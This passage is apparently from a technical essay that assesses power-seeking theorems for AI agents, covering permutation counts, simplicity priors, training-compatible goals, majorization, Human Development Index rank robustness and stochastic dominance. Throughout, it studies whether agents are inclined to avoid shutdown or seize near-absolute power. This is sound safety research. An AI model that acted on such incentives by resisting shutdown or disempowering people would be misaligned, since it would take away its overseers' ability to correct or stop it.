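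These fractions make the problem look worse than it is, because people don't choose a class of goals by including each possible goal at random. Igel and Toussaint's more relevant argument is that in most real problems some points are neighbours, and functions don't jump arbitrarily between them. Suppose the outcomes are room temperatures of 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and a goal's utility can change by at most 1 per degree. The goal 0, 1, 2, 3 qualifies, but its permutation 0, 3, 1, 2 does not. Igel and Toussaint prove that a class of functions is never closed under permutation if the largest jump it allows between neighbours is smaller than the largest range of any function in the class. Classes of goals that treat similar outcomes similarly usually meet this condition.

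*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that the rarity of closed sets led many researchers to conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems for search matter little in practice. That conclusion doesn't transfer directly to power. The search theorems state an exact equality, which the slightest asymmetry can break, but a claim about a majority of goals has a margin, so it can still hold under some asymmetry.

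### How much asymmetry a majority survives

Take an n-to-one majority, in which every dissenting goal has n agreeing partners of its own. Suppose that no goal is more than w times as likely as another goal in its orbit. Each partner is then at least 1/w times as likely as its dissenter, so

P(agree) ≥ (n/w) × P(dissent).

The agreeing side therefore stays at least as likely if w is at most n. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, so survival remains the more likely preference unless goals that favour death are more than twice as likely as their partners. With 1,001 end states, one of which is death, those goals would have to be more than 1,000 times as likely.

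The number n therefore measures how much we would have to know about an agent's goals before the count stops being a guide. Asymmetry can also strengthen the majority. Game designers normally penalise death, which makes goals that favour survival more common for that game than an even distribution would imply. Designers who want an AI system to accept shutdown try to make such goals less common.

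### Goals that people can specify

Practical goals usually depend on a few features of the outcome. A programmer who writes a reward function for Pac-Man gives points for each fruit rather than choosing a separate reward for every possible screen. Most permutations of those rewards among the screens follow no rule that anyone would write down.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can allow for this, because it only requires that the swaps that turn disagreeing goals into agreeing ones produce goals in the same class. The class doesn't have to be closed under every permutation. Whether the required swaps stay within the class depends on the features.

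Suppose an agent can walk past a mine and end up with nothing, or enter and come out with either coal or iron. If the three outcomes can have any utilities, the case is the same as Pac-Man, and entering is better for four deals out of six. Now suppose the agent's utility is one weight times its coal plus another weight times its iron. Having nothing is then always worth 0, and we can swap only the two weights. The agent walks past if both weights are negative and enters if at least one is positive, and swapping the weights changes neither choice. Entering is therefore better throughout some orbits and walking past is better throughout others, so ≥most ranks neither option above the other.

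The share of goals that favour the mine depends on how often both weights are negative. If the weights are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, three quarters of the goals favour the mine. The real share may well be higher, because most designers reward resources instead of punishing them. But that conclusion comes from knowledge of designers, not from the permutation count.

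A majority can also grow when goals depend only on features of the outcomes. Suppose going left leads to two rooms that each contain a triangle, and going right leads to three rooms, one with a circle and two with stars. If every room has its own utility, going right is better for 3/5 of the permutations of those utilities. If only the shape matters, two of the three shapes are on the right, so the share rises to 2/3.

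The majority can disappear if goals depend on more than the outcome. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of three steps, and pressing the left button first cuts it off from the world. If goals are about what happens in the world, one possible history follows from pressing left first and four follow from pressing right first, so most goals favour staying connected. If goals are about the sequence of presses, four sequences start with each button, so the count is tied. This is because an agent that cares only about which buttons it presses loses nothing by being cut off.

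### Simplicity priors

Instead of weighting all goals equally, we could give more weight to simple ones. A simplicity prior gives a goal u a weight of about 2^−K(u), where K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program for u, so each additional bit halves the weight. The goal "as many apples as possible" has a short program, but most relabelled versions of it have long ones, so the prior isn't symmetric under relabelling.

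We can still derive a bound. Suppose one swap turns every dissenter into a goal that favours the more powerful position, and that a program for this swap takes c bits. A program for the swapped goal can then consist of the original goal's program followed by the program for the swap, so it is at most c bits longer. Each dissenter therefore has a partner with at least 2^−c of its weight. Adding up over all dissenters gives

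P(agree) ≥ 2^−c × P(dissent).

This bound is no better with n different swaps than with one, so a thousand-to-one majority gives no better bound than a one-to-one majority. The program also has to specify which of the n swaps it uses, which takes about log₂ n bits. This divides the weight of each partner by n, which cancels the gain from having n partners. Varying the code lengths doesn't help, because shorter codes for some swaps force longer codes on the rest.

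The value of c may also be large. The right swap depends on the environment, so a program that finds it may have to include a description of the whole environment. If that description takes 100 bits, the bound is about 10^−30, so nearly all the weight could still be on goals that favour the less powerful position.

The true probability could be much higher than the bound, because many goals that favour power are simple in their own right and the bound counts them only as swapped versions of other goals. But a simplicity prior can also cancel a very large majority. In the example with 1,001 end states, suppose each goal values a single end state and the program for "death" takes 3 bits. Each of the other 1,000 goals also takes 3 bits to specify survival, plus 10 more to pick one end state out of 1,000. Death then has a weight of 2^−3, or 0.125, while the other goals have a weight of 2^−13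 each, which adds up to 0.122. The survival goals outnumber the death goal by a thousand to one, but under this prior the two sides are almost equally likely.

### How an agent comes by its goals

Thorstad objects that we learn little about any actual agent from permuted goals. His example uses an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can shut itself down, enter a left room or enter a right room. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the two right-room states, it enters the right room instead.

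This agent's orbit has 1,680 goals. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is uniquely best under 321 of them, ties for best under 149, and is worse than one of the rooms under 1,210. So staying on is better under 72% of the goals in the orbit. But the agent acts on its own goal, so the other 1,679 don't affect what it does.

Thorstad considers one way the count might be relevant. Perhaps the agent was lucky to end up with values that favour shutdown, and a slightly different design or training environment would have given it one of the other permutations. Thorstad replies with the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the two values would make Thorstad a robber. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations, 18 of which favour a crime. But thinking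 of more crimes doesn't raise Thorstad's chance of growing up to be a criminal.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people actually make. If we ignore those choices, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives. They may be right, but counting permutations can't establish how hard this is. Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a better reply, because it lets a permutation stand for a different input to a training process, so we don't have to imagine the same agent living another life. The count then describes what the process would produce across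 many inputs, though we still can't infer from it which inputs designers are likely to choose.

The main disagreement is about whether additional bad outcomes make a bad goal more likely or only divide the same probability among more outcomes. Both can happen. Suppose a designer sets the values of 1,000 outcomes one by one, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistakenly being valued above shutdown. The probability of at least one mistake is then 99.996%. If there is instead a single 1% chance that training fails to teach the agent to accept shutdown, the risk is 1% whether there are ten other outcomes or a million. The old lady example is of this second kind, because someone who learns not to harm people learns to avoid robbery, blackmail and murder all at once. The count is therefore informative about agents whose goals go wrong outcome by outcome, but a poor guide to probability for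 agents that learn general rules.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's other objection is about how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its option set contains copies of everything the two rooms offer. The theorems of Turner and colleagues then imply that most goals favour entering Dreamland.

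Thorstad presents a dilemma. If this prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix, because we can offer Dreamland to any agent that refuses to shut down. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that one dream is much like another, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour, and we can't infer that agents avoid shutdown just because the model represents it as a single state.

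The effect appears in a version of Pac-Man where 1,000 dream states, together called Dreamland, replace death, and the cherry and the apple remain. If every state has its own utility, Dreamland contains the best outcome in 1,000 of every 1,002 permutations of those utilities, or 99.8%. If the agent values all dreams equally, Dreamland counts as one outcome among three, and the share falls to one third.

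Defenders can reasonably answer the suggested easy fix by pointing out that an agent outside Dreamland can usually count sheep too. If it can do so in as many ways outside as inside, the outside option set contains a copy of Dreamland's plus other options, so most goals favour staying out. Most goals would favour entering Dreamland only if it offered more distinct outcomes than the rest of the world.

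The count still depends on how we divide up outcomes. It is meaningful only if we separate outcomes that the agent might value differently and merge those it would value alike. That requires knowing something about the agent's goals, so the count can't start from complete ignorance. Power scores have the same problem, since merging outcomes B and C in the urn example reversed the ranking of veto and boost.

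### What follows without a symmetric prior

Gallow also asks what we can infer about an agent's choices while assuming little about its desires. In Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds that such agents are biased towards preserving their options, keeping their current aims, and leaving less of the future to chance.

Gallow doesn't think these biases add up to a drive to disempower people. Thorstad reports two of Gallow's reasons. Disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open is also weaker than a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

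A recent reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026), tries to do without any distribution over goals. It derives the direction of an agent's incentive regarding human override from premises about the agent's persistence, so Gallow's objections to specifying a distribution don't apply to it. Like the inclusion test, this approach needs no prior. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. An agent may have some reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, and still accept shutdown because other reasons are stronger.

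### Goals compatible with training

Another response is to use what we know about an agent's training and assume symmetry only for the rest. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions for which the agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training.

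One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and others lead to further states it never saw in training. They permute only the rewards of unseen states, so the permuted goals still fit the training data. The argument has three steps.

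1. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward of a recurrent state, one it can keep returning to, again and again. If γ is high enough, its discounted visits to that state add up to more than 1. For a state that it can first reach after ten steps and then revisit every ten steps, a γ of 0.93 is enough.
2. Suppose shutdown is optimal and no reward is negative. The shutdown reward must then be higher than the recurrent state's reward, because the agent could otherwise do better by returning to that state.
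3. Swapping the two rewards puts the higher one on the recurrent state, and shutdown stops being optimal. Each suitable recurrent state provides a different swap.

If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. As γ approaches 1, every recurrent state the agent can reach becomes suitable.

We can assume a weaker form of symmetry than the original count does, because the proof about shuffled utilities still works if we shuffle only some of the outcomes. A majority in each of the resulting smaller orbits is equivalent to a majority under every prior that stays the same when we swap rewards among unseen states. Such a prior can include any amount of detail about the states the agent has seen.

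Several of the assumptions are still demanding, and Krakovna and Kramar list most of them as subjects for future work. The ban on negative rewards is essential. If every state has a reward of −1, the agent receives −1 once if it shuts down and −1 at every step if it stays on, so it shuts down, and no swap changes that. Their setting also rules out any route from the new state back to the states seen in training. The argument also requires that the agent could not have reached unseen states during training by acting differently. Otherwise, a swap might put a high reward in one of those states, so that the agent's training behaviour was no longer optimal and the swapped goal fell outside the set.

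The hardest assumption to defend is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Under that assumption, the rewards of unseen states are not systematically connected to those of seen ones, so we would expect an agent to behave arbitrarily when the coin moves. The CoinRun agent instead carried on towards the end of the level, which had always coincided with reward in training. The way agents generalise from training is therefore evidence about their goals in new situations, and a uniform choice ignores it.

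The conclusion about shutdown may still be true. An agent that wants to reach the end of a level has a reason to stay on until it gets there, and many other goals that training could plausibly produce give a similar reason. But this argument relies on what those goals have in common, so one would have to check it for the goals in question, and the figure of n/(n + 1) doesn't apply to it.

### Judging whether symmetry is reasonable

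The following checks help to decide whether a majority over permuted goals is evidence about a particular agent.

1. Merge the outcomes that the agent would probably value alike, such as different ways of being switched off or different dreams, and count again. If the majority disappears, it depended on how someone drew up the list.
2. Write down a plausible goal that favours the less powerful position, and apply the swap to it. If nobody would specify the swapped goal and no training process would produce it, it shouldn't count as a partner.
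3. Look for outcomes whose utility is fixed, such as having nothing in the mine example, and for goals under which everything else is worse. Permutations can't turn these goals into agreeing ones.
4. Compare the size of the majority with what is known about the agent. If dissenting goals could easily be n times as likely as their partners, an n-to-one count settles nothing. Two-to-one majorities rarely survive this check.
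5. Ask how the agent's goal could go wrong. Independent mistakes about single outcomes make the number of outcomes important, while a single failure to learn a general rule does not.
6. If some of the agent's values are known, hold them fixed and permute only the rest. The prior then has to be symmetric only for outcomes about which there is no information.
7. Try at least one asymmetric prior, such as a simplicity prior or one that treats similar outcomes similarly. If the ranking changes, report it together with the symmetry assumption, as one would report a power score together with its prior.

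## Pairs that no robust test can rank

Some pairs of positions stay unranked even if we assume that the goal prior is symmetric. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no ranking of decision trees can both predict choices and cover every pair of trees. To predict choices, a ranking must place one tree at least as high as another only if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first. This has to hold under every prior that meets the conditions for a random agent, which include being symmetric and ruling out no region of possible goals.

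### The proof

Take n outcomes, where n is at least three, and two positions.

- Veto: the agent removes one outcome, and each of the others has probability 1/(n − 1).
- Boost: the agent names one outcome, which then has probability 3/(n + 2), while each of the others has 1/(n + 2).

With n = 3, these are the veto and boost of the urn example.

1. Suppose first that one outcome is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. An agent with a veto removes the bad outcome and gets 1. An agent with a boost can't get rid of it, so it gets (n + 1)/(n + 2). Every agent chooses the veto.
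2. Now suppose that one outcome is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. A veto is worth 1/(n − 1) and a boost 3/(n + 2). The boost is worth more whenever 3(n − 1) is greater than n + 2, which is true from n = 3 upwards. Every agent chooses the boost.
3. Both priors are symmetric, but they rule out nearly all goals, which the conditions forbid. We can fix this by giving either prior 99% of the weight and spreading the other 1% over all possible goals. The agent then still makes the same choice at least 99% of the time.
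4. A complete ranking has to place veto at least as high as boost, or boost at least as high as veto. The prior from step 2 refutes the first ranking, and the prior from step 1 refutes the second.

The pair can't be ranked as a tie, because a tie would mean that agents choose the two equally often under every prior. Allowing cycles doesn't make the pair rankable either, since the proof never assumes that the ranking is transitive.

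The result also applies to every power score, because a score ranks all pairs. Tarsney mentions one that doesn't use utilities. It is the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give to that set. With three outcomes, veto scores 0.69 and boost 0.65. With four outcomes they tie, and with five or more boost scores higher. So the score misranks the pair for agents that want one particular outcome when there are three outcomes, and for agents that want to avoid one when there are five or more.

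### What we would need to know about the agent

The agents in step 1 are easy to please, since they like every outcome but one, while those in step 2 are hard to please. The table gives the value of each position for both kinds of agent as the number of outcomes grows. The last column gives the share of agents that would choose the veto if the utilities were independent and uniform.

| Outcomes | Easy to please: veto, boost | Hard to please: veto, boost | Choose veto, uniform utilities |
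|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.60 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.00, 0.86 | 0.25, 0.43 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.11, 0.25 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.03 | under 0.01% |

For this pair, the choice depends only on the average value of the outcomes other than the worst and best, once the goal is rescaled so that the worst is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The veto is worth more if this average is above (2n − 5)/(3n − 6). This threshold is 1/3 with three outcomes and 5/8 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows. Uniform utilities average about 1/2, which is why almost nobody in the last row chooses the veto.

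To predict what an agent with an unknown goal will choose, we need to know whether more than half of the probability lies above the threshold. The position with the higher average value is not always the one most agents choose. Suppose there are three outcomes, with m = 0 for 60% of agents and m = 1 for the other 40%. Veto then has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.68, but 60% of the agents choose boost.

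Knowing how an agent got its goal might be enough to rank such a pair. An agent trained to hit one exact target probably finds most outcomes nearly worthless, while an agent trained only to avoid a few kinds of accident probably finds most of them fine. Symmetry alone does not determine whether an agent values few outcomes or most of them.

The ranking of other pairs depends on other features of the goal. Tarsney contrasts agents whose utilities cluster tightly, apart from a few outliers, with agents whose utilities fall into a good half and a bad half. Agents with clustered utilities want influence over the few extreme outcomes, while the others mainly want to end up somewhere in the good half.

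An agent faces ten possible outcomes and can hold one of two positions. One is a boost, and the other lets the agent pick any five outcomes and draws one of them at random. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the draw from five, which is worth 0.60 to it, while the boost is worth 0.42. An agent that values one outcome at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.25 prefers the boost, which is worth 0.42 to it, while the draw is worth 0.40. Both agents' utilities average 0.3, so average utility doesn't determine which of these two positions an agent prefers, although it does for veto and boost.

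### The share of pairs ranked

The share of pairs that a test ranks, counting ties as ranked, measures how complete the test is. N positions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. In the urn example, inclusion ranks five of the six pairs, or 83%. The share depends heavily on which positions are compared, so it means little without a list of them.

The consequences of leaving a pair unranked depend on what the ranking is for. A forecaster can't make a prediction about the pair but can say so, usually with little harm. The rule "never move to a more powerful position" no longer works as a constraint, because it doesn't determine whether an agent may trade a veto for a boost. A designer who must give an agent one or the other has to choose on some other basis.

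### Why the share falls as outcomes multiply

We can see how the share changes by looking at a larger family of positions. In each position, the agent has a fixed list of n probabilities and decides which outcome gets which one. All four positions in the urn example belong to this family. Free choice has the list (1, 0, 0), veto has (1/2, 1/2, 0), boost has (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), and no control has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

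Within this family, inclusion is the same as majorization, a well-studied relation. One list majorizes another if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024), in *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization*, review the theorem behind this equivalence: a list majorizes exactly the mixtures of its own reorderings.

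The sum of the k largest entries is the value a position makes attainable for an agent that values k outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0. The agent with k = 1 is the hardest to please, and the one with k = n − 1 is the easiest. One position ranks above another only if these two agents and all those in between agree. The first sum is higher for boost (0.6 against 0.5) and the second is higher for veto (1 against 0.8), so neither position ranks above the other.

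Whenever two sums disagree like this, we can repeat Tarsney's proof with the two corresponding kinds of agent, so no test that is reliable under every symmetric prior can rank the pair. In this family, then, no robust test can rank a larger share of pairs than inclusion does.

Suppose we draw the lists at random, with all lists equally likely. With two outcomes, every pair is ranked. With three, exactly 3/4 of pairs are, which follows from integrating over the possible lists. Physicists have studied larger numbers of outcomes, because majorization also determines which quantum states can be converted into which others. Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence* that the share of ranked pairs tends to zero as the number of outcomes, n, grows. In their simulations, with n up to 1,024, the share fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.41.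 At that rate, doubling the number of outcomes reduces the share by about a quarter.

Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024), in *Entangled states are typically incomparable*, explain why. For any single k, the sum of the k largest entries is equally likely to be larger for either list. Sums for neighbouring values of k nearly always favour the same list, but sums for widely spaced values are almost independent. One list majorizes the other only if all the sums favour it, and this is less likely for longer lists because they have more nearly independent sums. They also proved an upper limit on the share of pairs in which one list majorizes the other, and this limit shrinks like (n/log n)^−1/16. That is much slower than the decline in the simulations, and they don't expect it to be the true rate.

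Even if we know the order in which an agent prefers the outcomes, we can't rank many pairs of random lotteries without knowing the utilities. When the lotteries leave the agent no further choice, an exact result of Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues implies that we can rank a share 2/n of the pairs, where n is the number of outcomes. That is 20% with ten outcomes and 2% with a hundred.

However, the share of unranked pairs can make the problem look worse than it is. The same 2024 paper proves that for two random lists with very many entries, each sum for one list is within a small percentage of the matching sum for the other. If the worst outcome is set at 0, each position is then worth nearly as much as the other for *every* goal. Most random pairs are therefore unranked but close to tied, although they approach a tie slowly as n grows. Tests that overlook small losses could treat such pairs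 as ties.

Veto and boost don't become close in this way. With many outcomes, a hard-to-please agent is nearly three times as likely to get what it wants with a boost as with a veto.

### Gridworlds

Researchers often illustrate power with gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. Nobody seems to have published what share of pairs in gridworlds a robust test ranks, either for power or for the simpler question of which cells the agent can reach.

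In an open square grid, suppose the agent can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. As before, we ignore the reward for the current step. Then, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, inclusion ranks no pair of cells. From each cell in a pair, the agent can reach some cell on the next step that it can't reach that soon from the other. If a goal rewards only that cell, the agent does better starting from the position closer to it.

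If the agent instead maximises its average reward over an endless future, all cells tie, because it can get from any cell to any other and the delay doesn't lower its average. In a nine-cell grid, this change alone raises the share from none of the 36 pairs to all 36. A published share for gridworlds would therefore need to come with the discount factor and separate counts for ties and strict rankings.

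### A measured case: the Human Development Index

Economists have good data on a similar problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) scored countries on health, education and income, and until 2010 it weighted the three equally in a simple average. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) asked how many of its rankings would hold under every choice of weights. A ranking of two countries holds under every choice exactly when the higher-ranked country scores at least as high on all three components.

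In the 2004 data for 177 countries, 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs passed this test, or 69.8%. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of 45 pairs did. The size of the gap between two countries poorly predicted whether the pair would pass. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia kept its lead under all weights, but Canada overtook Ireland if 0.05 of weight was moved to health from each of the other two components.

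Foster and colleagues applied the same test to other indices.

| Index | Components | Pairs ranked the same way under all weights |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% |
| HDI, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 47.4% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 6 | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 10 | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% |

The three versions of the Environmental Performance Index use the same data and give every country the same overall score, differing only in how finely they divide the components. Foster and colleagues prove that adding components does not in itself reduce the share of robust rankings. Replacing a component with copies that split its weight leaves that share unchanged. The share falls when the new components disagree with one another. If the three components of the HDI were independent, only about 25% of pairs would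 have a robust ranking. The actual share is much higher because healthy countries also tend to be rich and well educated.

The 2012 version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* points out that one can describe a menu of options by the value of its best option under each of several utility functions. This allows a direct comparison with power, in which a country corresponds to a position, a component to a goal, and the weights to a goal prior. A ranking holds under all weights when it holds for every goal.

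We shouldn't expect robust tests to rank 70% of pairs of positions by power, as they do for pairs of countries on the Human Development Index (HDI). The HDI has only three components, which mostly rise together, whereas there are infinitely many goals, and many of them conflict. The 177 countries also range from very poor to very rich, and an agent seldom chooses between positions that far apart. The top ten countries may be a better model of a real choice, because they are similar and each is ahead on something.

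If the weights can move only a quarter of the way from equal weights towards the extremes, the share rises to 91.8% for all countries and 46.7% for the top ten. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from extreme weights. Ignoring extreme goal priors in the same way would require a judgment about agents, which the HDI data can't settle.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that unranked pairs matter less if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Inclusion ranks absolute power strictly above every position that falls short of it. No real agent will have absolute power, but near-absolute power should be nearly as attractive.

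If an agent can bring about any outcome it chooses with probability at least 1 − δ, its position is worth at least 1 − δ for every goal that scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so no other position can be better by more than δ. For example, no robust test can rank the free choice that fails 1% of the time above a veto, but an agent that prefers the veto gains at most 0.01 from it.

Tarsney adds that the probability of choosing near-absolute power is also close to the probability of choosing absolute power. This also requires exact ties to have probability zero. Suppose half of all agents like two of the three outcomes exactly equally. These agents are indifferent between free choice and a veto, so they toss a coin, and about three quarters of all agents pick free choice. If free choice has the slightest fault, every indifferent agent switches to the veto, and the share picking free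 choice drops to about half.

Rankings based on permutation counts are also clearer when one position offers far more outcomes than another. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full Pac-Man game, dying immediately is optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power also depends on how easy the agent is to please. Suppose an agent with no control can try to get free choice, and failure leaves it with its worst outcome. With three outcomes, every agent would accept a risk of failure of up to 1/3. With 1,000 outcomes, an agent that wants only one of them would accept a risk of up to 99.9%, but an agent that dislikes only one would accept no more than 0.1%. Tarsney allows for this with exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and for cases where seeking power has large drawbacks.

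Thorstad's objection that useful power may not be worth its drawbacks applies even to absolute power. Most people would turn down world domination, and not only because they expect to fail. To predict that an AI system would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, one would have to show either that the system cares far too little about that result or that it values some achievable goal enough to outweigh it. A ranking of positions by power can't establish either claim.

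Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, so we can't be certain of any particular choice. But if we know nothing about the agent's goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake, so on balance it may still be more likely to choose the stronger position. This argument depends on our knowing nothing about those goals, whereas developers who train systems to accept human control are trying to make the aversion much more common than the attraction.

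The gaps matter more in what Tarsney calls a multipolar world, where power is spread over many agents and even the strongest can't expect to get close to absolute power. There, seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out other options, such as a quiet private life. Most choices are between middling positions that each offer something the other lacks, as veto and boost do. We can therefore predict little about what an agent will choose from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

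### When a number is better than no answer

People who prefer power scores can reply that when a test doesn't rank two positions, the designer still has to choose one, perhaps out of habit or because it is cheaper. That choice favours some goals over others just as a prior would, but nobody has written the weights down. Foster and colleagues report that the makers of equally weighted indices use the same defence, admitting that equal weights are almost certainly wrong but regarding them as the least deficient choice and the one likely to cause the least disagreement.

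Stating the weights also lets critics challenge them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, objected to the monetary values the HDI implicitly placed on longer lives and more schooling, which critics could calculate because the index's formula was published. A list of unranked countries would have offended fewer people, but it would also have given critics less to correct.

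The case for a number is strongest when a test can't rank a pair because of goals that hardly anyone takes seriously. Inclusion can't rank the slightly faulty free choice above a veto, yet if m is uniform, more than 99% of agents would prefer the free choice. Someone who treated the two as equally good because the test doesn't rank them would be ignoring most of what they know. A test that can't determine which choice is more likely also gives no reason to relax, because, as Tarsney points out, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

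These arguments are much weaker for veto and boost with three outcomes, because people with sensible priors could disagree about whether m is above or below 1/3. A score for this pair is useful mainly if it comes with that threshold, so that the designer can see what to find out about the agent before choosing.

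## Relaxing dominance to allow a few exceptions

Inclusion can't rank a free choice that fails 1% of the time above a veto, because the veto is very slightly better for a few goals. The same difficulty arises in ranking investments. In *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, Leshno and Levy (2002) compare one dollar for certain with a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. The standard tests for risky prospects leave this pair unranked, because someone who gets no benefit from money beyond the first dollar would take the dollar. Leshno and Levy doubt that such people exist, and they propose tests that ignore them.

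We can apply these tests to power by treating attainable value as a random quantity. If we draw a goal from a prior, each position has a distribution of attainable values, just as an investment has a distribution of returns. In the urn example with m uniform, veto's value is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and boost's is uniform between 0.6 and 0.8. The theorems below are published results about random quantities in general, but nobody seems to have published work applying them to attainable value, so every use of them here to compare positions is a proposal.

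### First-order and second-order dominance

Let F_X(t) be the probability, under the prior, that position X is worth t or less. F_X is the cumulative distribution function of X's attainable value, and a lower curve is better.

X first-order dominates Y if F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) at every t, meaning that X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given threshold. Equivalently, the average of φ(attainable value) is at least as high for X as for Y for every function φ that never decreases.

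In finance, φ is an investor's utility for money. Here attainable value is already a utility, so we can instead take φ to describe an evaluator, such as a designer choosing controls for a user whose goal is unknown. The shape of φ shows how much the evaluator cares about an improvement at each level of attainable value. If φ is a straight line, the evaluator ranks positions by average attainable value, which is the usual power score. Heitzig and Potham's score squares each capability before adding, so its φ is a curve that gets steeper. A designer who only wants the user to get at least 0.6 has a φ that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.6. If one position first-order dominates another, all these evaluators rank it at least as high.

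Second-order dominance requires only that, for every t, the area under F_X up to t is no larger than the area under F_Y up to t. This holds exactly when every evaluator whose φ never decreases and never gets steeper ranks X at least as high as Y. Such evaluators care at least as much about improving a low attainable value as a high one. Economists call investors of this kind risk-averse.

Neither test ranks veto and boost when m is uniform. Veto can't dominate boost at either order, because veto is worth less than 0.6 to a fifth of agents, while boost is worth at least 0.6 to all of them. Boost can't dominate veto either, because its average value is 0.70 and veto's is 0.75, and both classes of evaluators include the one who compares averages.

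Other priors give a different result. Both values rise with m and cross at m = 1/3, so boost second-order dominates veto exactly when the mean of m under the prior is at most 1/3. Veto dominates boost only if the prior gives no weight to values of m below 1/3. Second-order dominance therefore favours boost, which has the higher minimum value.

### What a comparison of distributions requires

Comparing distributions requires a prior and a common scale, while inclusion requires neither. The scale is needed because the comparison treats a value of 0.7 under one goal as equal to 0.7 under another. A class of priors can sometimes replace the single prior. For example, the condition on sorted orbit lists is equivalent to first-order dominance under every symmetric prior.

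Second-order dominance ranks more pairs on the same assumption. Under a symmetric prior, guaranteed A is equally likely to be worth 1, m or 0. Boost is worth 3/5 + m/5 wherever A comes in the agent's ranking, and that is more than the average of guaranteed A's three values. Every second-order evaluator prefers a fixed value to a spread of values with a lower average. Boost therefore second-order dominates guaranteed A, although neither majority counts nor sorted lists rank this pair.

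The same reasoning ranks having no control above being guaranteed A. This is hard to accept as a claim about power, because the agent has no choice in either position. Having no control is worth (1 + m)/3 to every agent with a given m, while being guaranteed A suits some of them perfectly and others not at all. Second-order dominance can rank a position higher because its value varies less across goals, even when the agent can't influence anything.

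First-order dominance doesn't have this problem, but it also ignores which goal gets which value. For example, in the pair of urns that exposed the gap in Tarsney's Proposition 3, the first has three A tickets, two B and one C, and the second has one A, three B and two C. If an agent wants exactly one outcome, and each is equally likely to be the one it wants, either urn is equally likely to be worth 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6, so the distributions are identical. Suppose the agent at the first urn can also move 0.01 of probability to an outcome of its choice. The first urn then first-order dominates the second, but the two thirds of agents that want B or C still prefer the second. An evaluator can therefore use dominance between distributions to compare options, but not to predict which one an agent would choose.

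### The violation share

Leshno and Levy's *almost stochastic dominance* allows the wrong curve to be ahead in places, provided that the area involved is small. To test whether X almost dominates Y at first order, we compute

violation share = (area where F_X is above F_Y) / (total area between the curves).

X almost dominates Y if this share is at most a chosen tolerance ε, which must be below 1/2. *Almost Dominance* (2023) notes that a share of zero is ordinary first-order dominance. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) measures how far a pair is from dominance by the smallest tolerance that would rank the pair.

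For veto over boost with m uniform, the calculation has four steps.

1. Veto's curve is 2t − 1 between 0.5 and 1. Boost's curve is 5t − 3 between 0.6 and 0.8.
2. They cross where 2t − 1 = 5t − 3, so at t = 2/3. This is the value of both positions at m = 1/3.
3. Below 2/3, veto's curve is higher, which counts against veto. The area between the curves there is 1/36 − 1/90 = 1/60, or about 0.0167.
4. Above 2/3, boost's curve is higher, and the area is 1/15, or about 0.0667. The total area is 0.0833, so the violation share is 0.0167/0.0833 = 20%.

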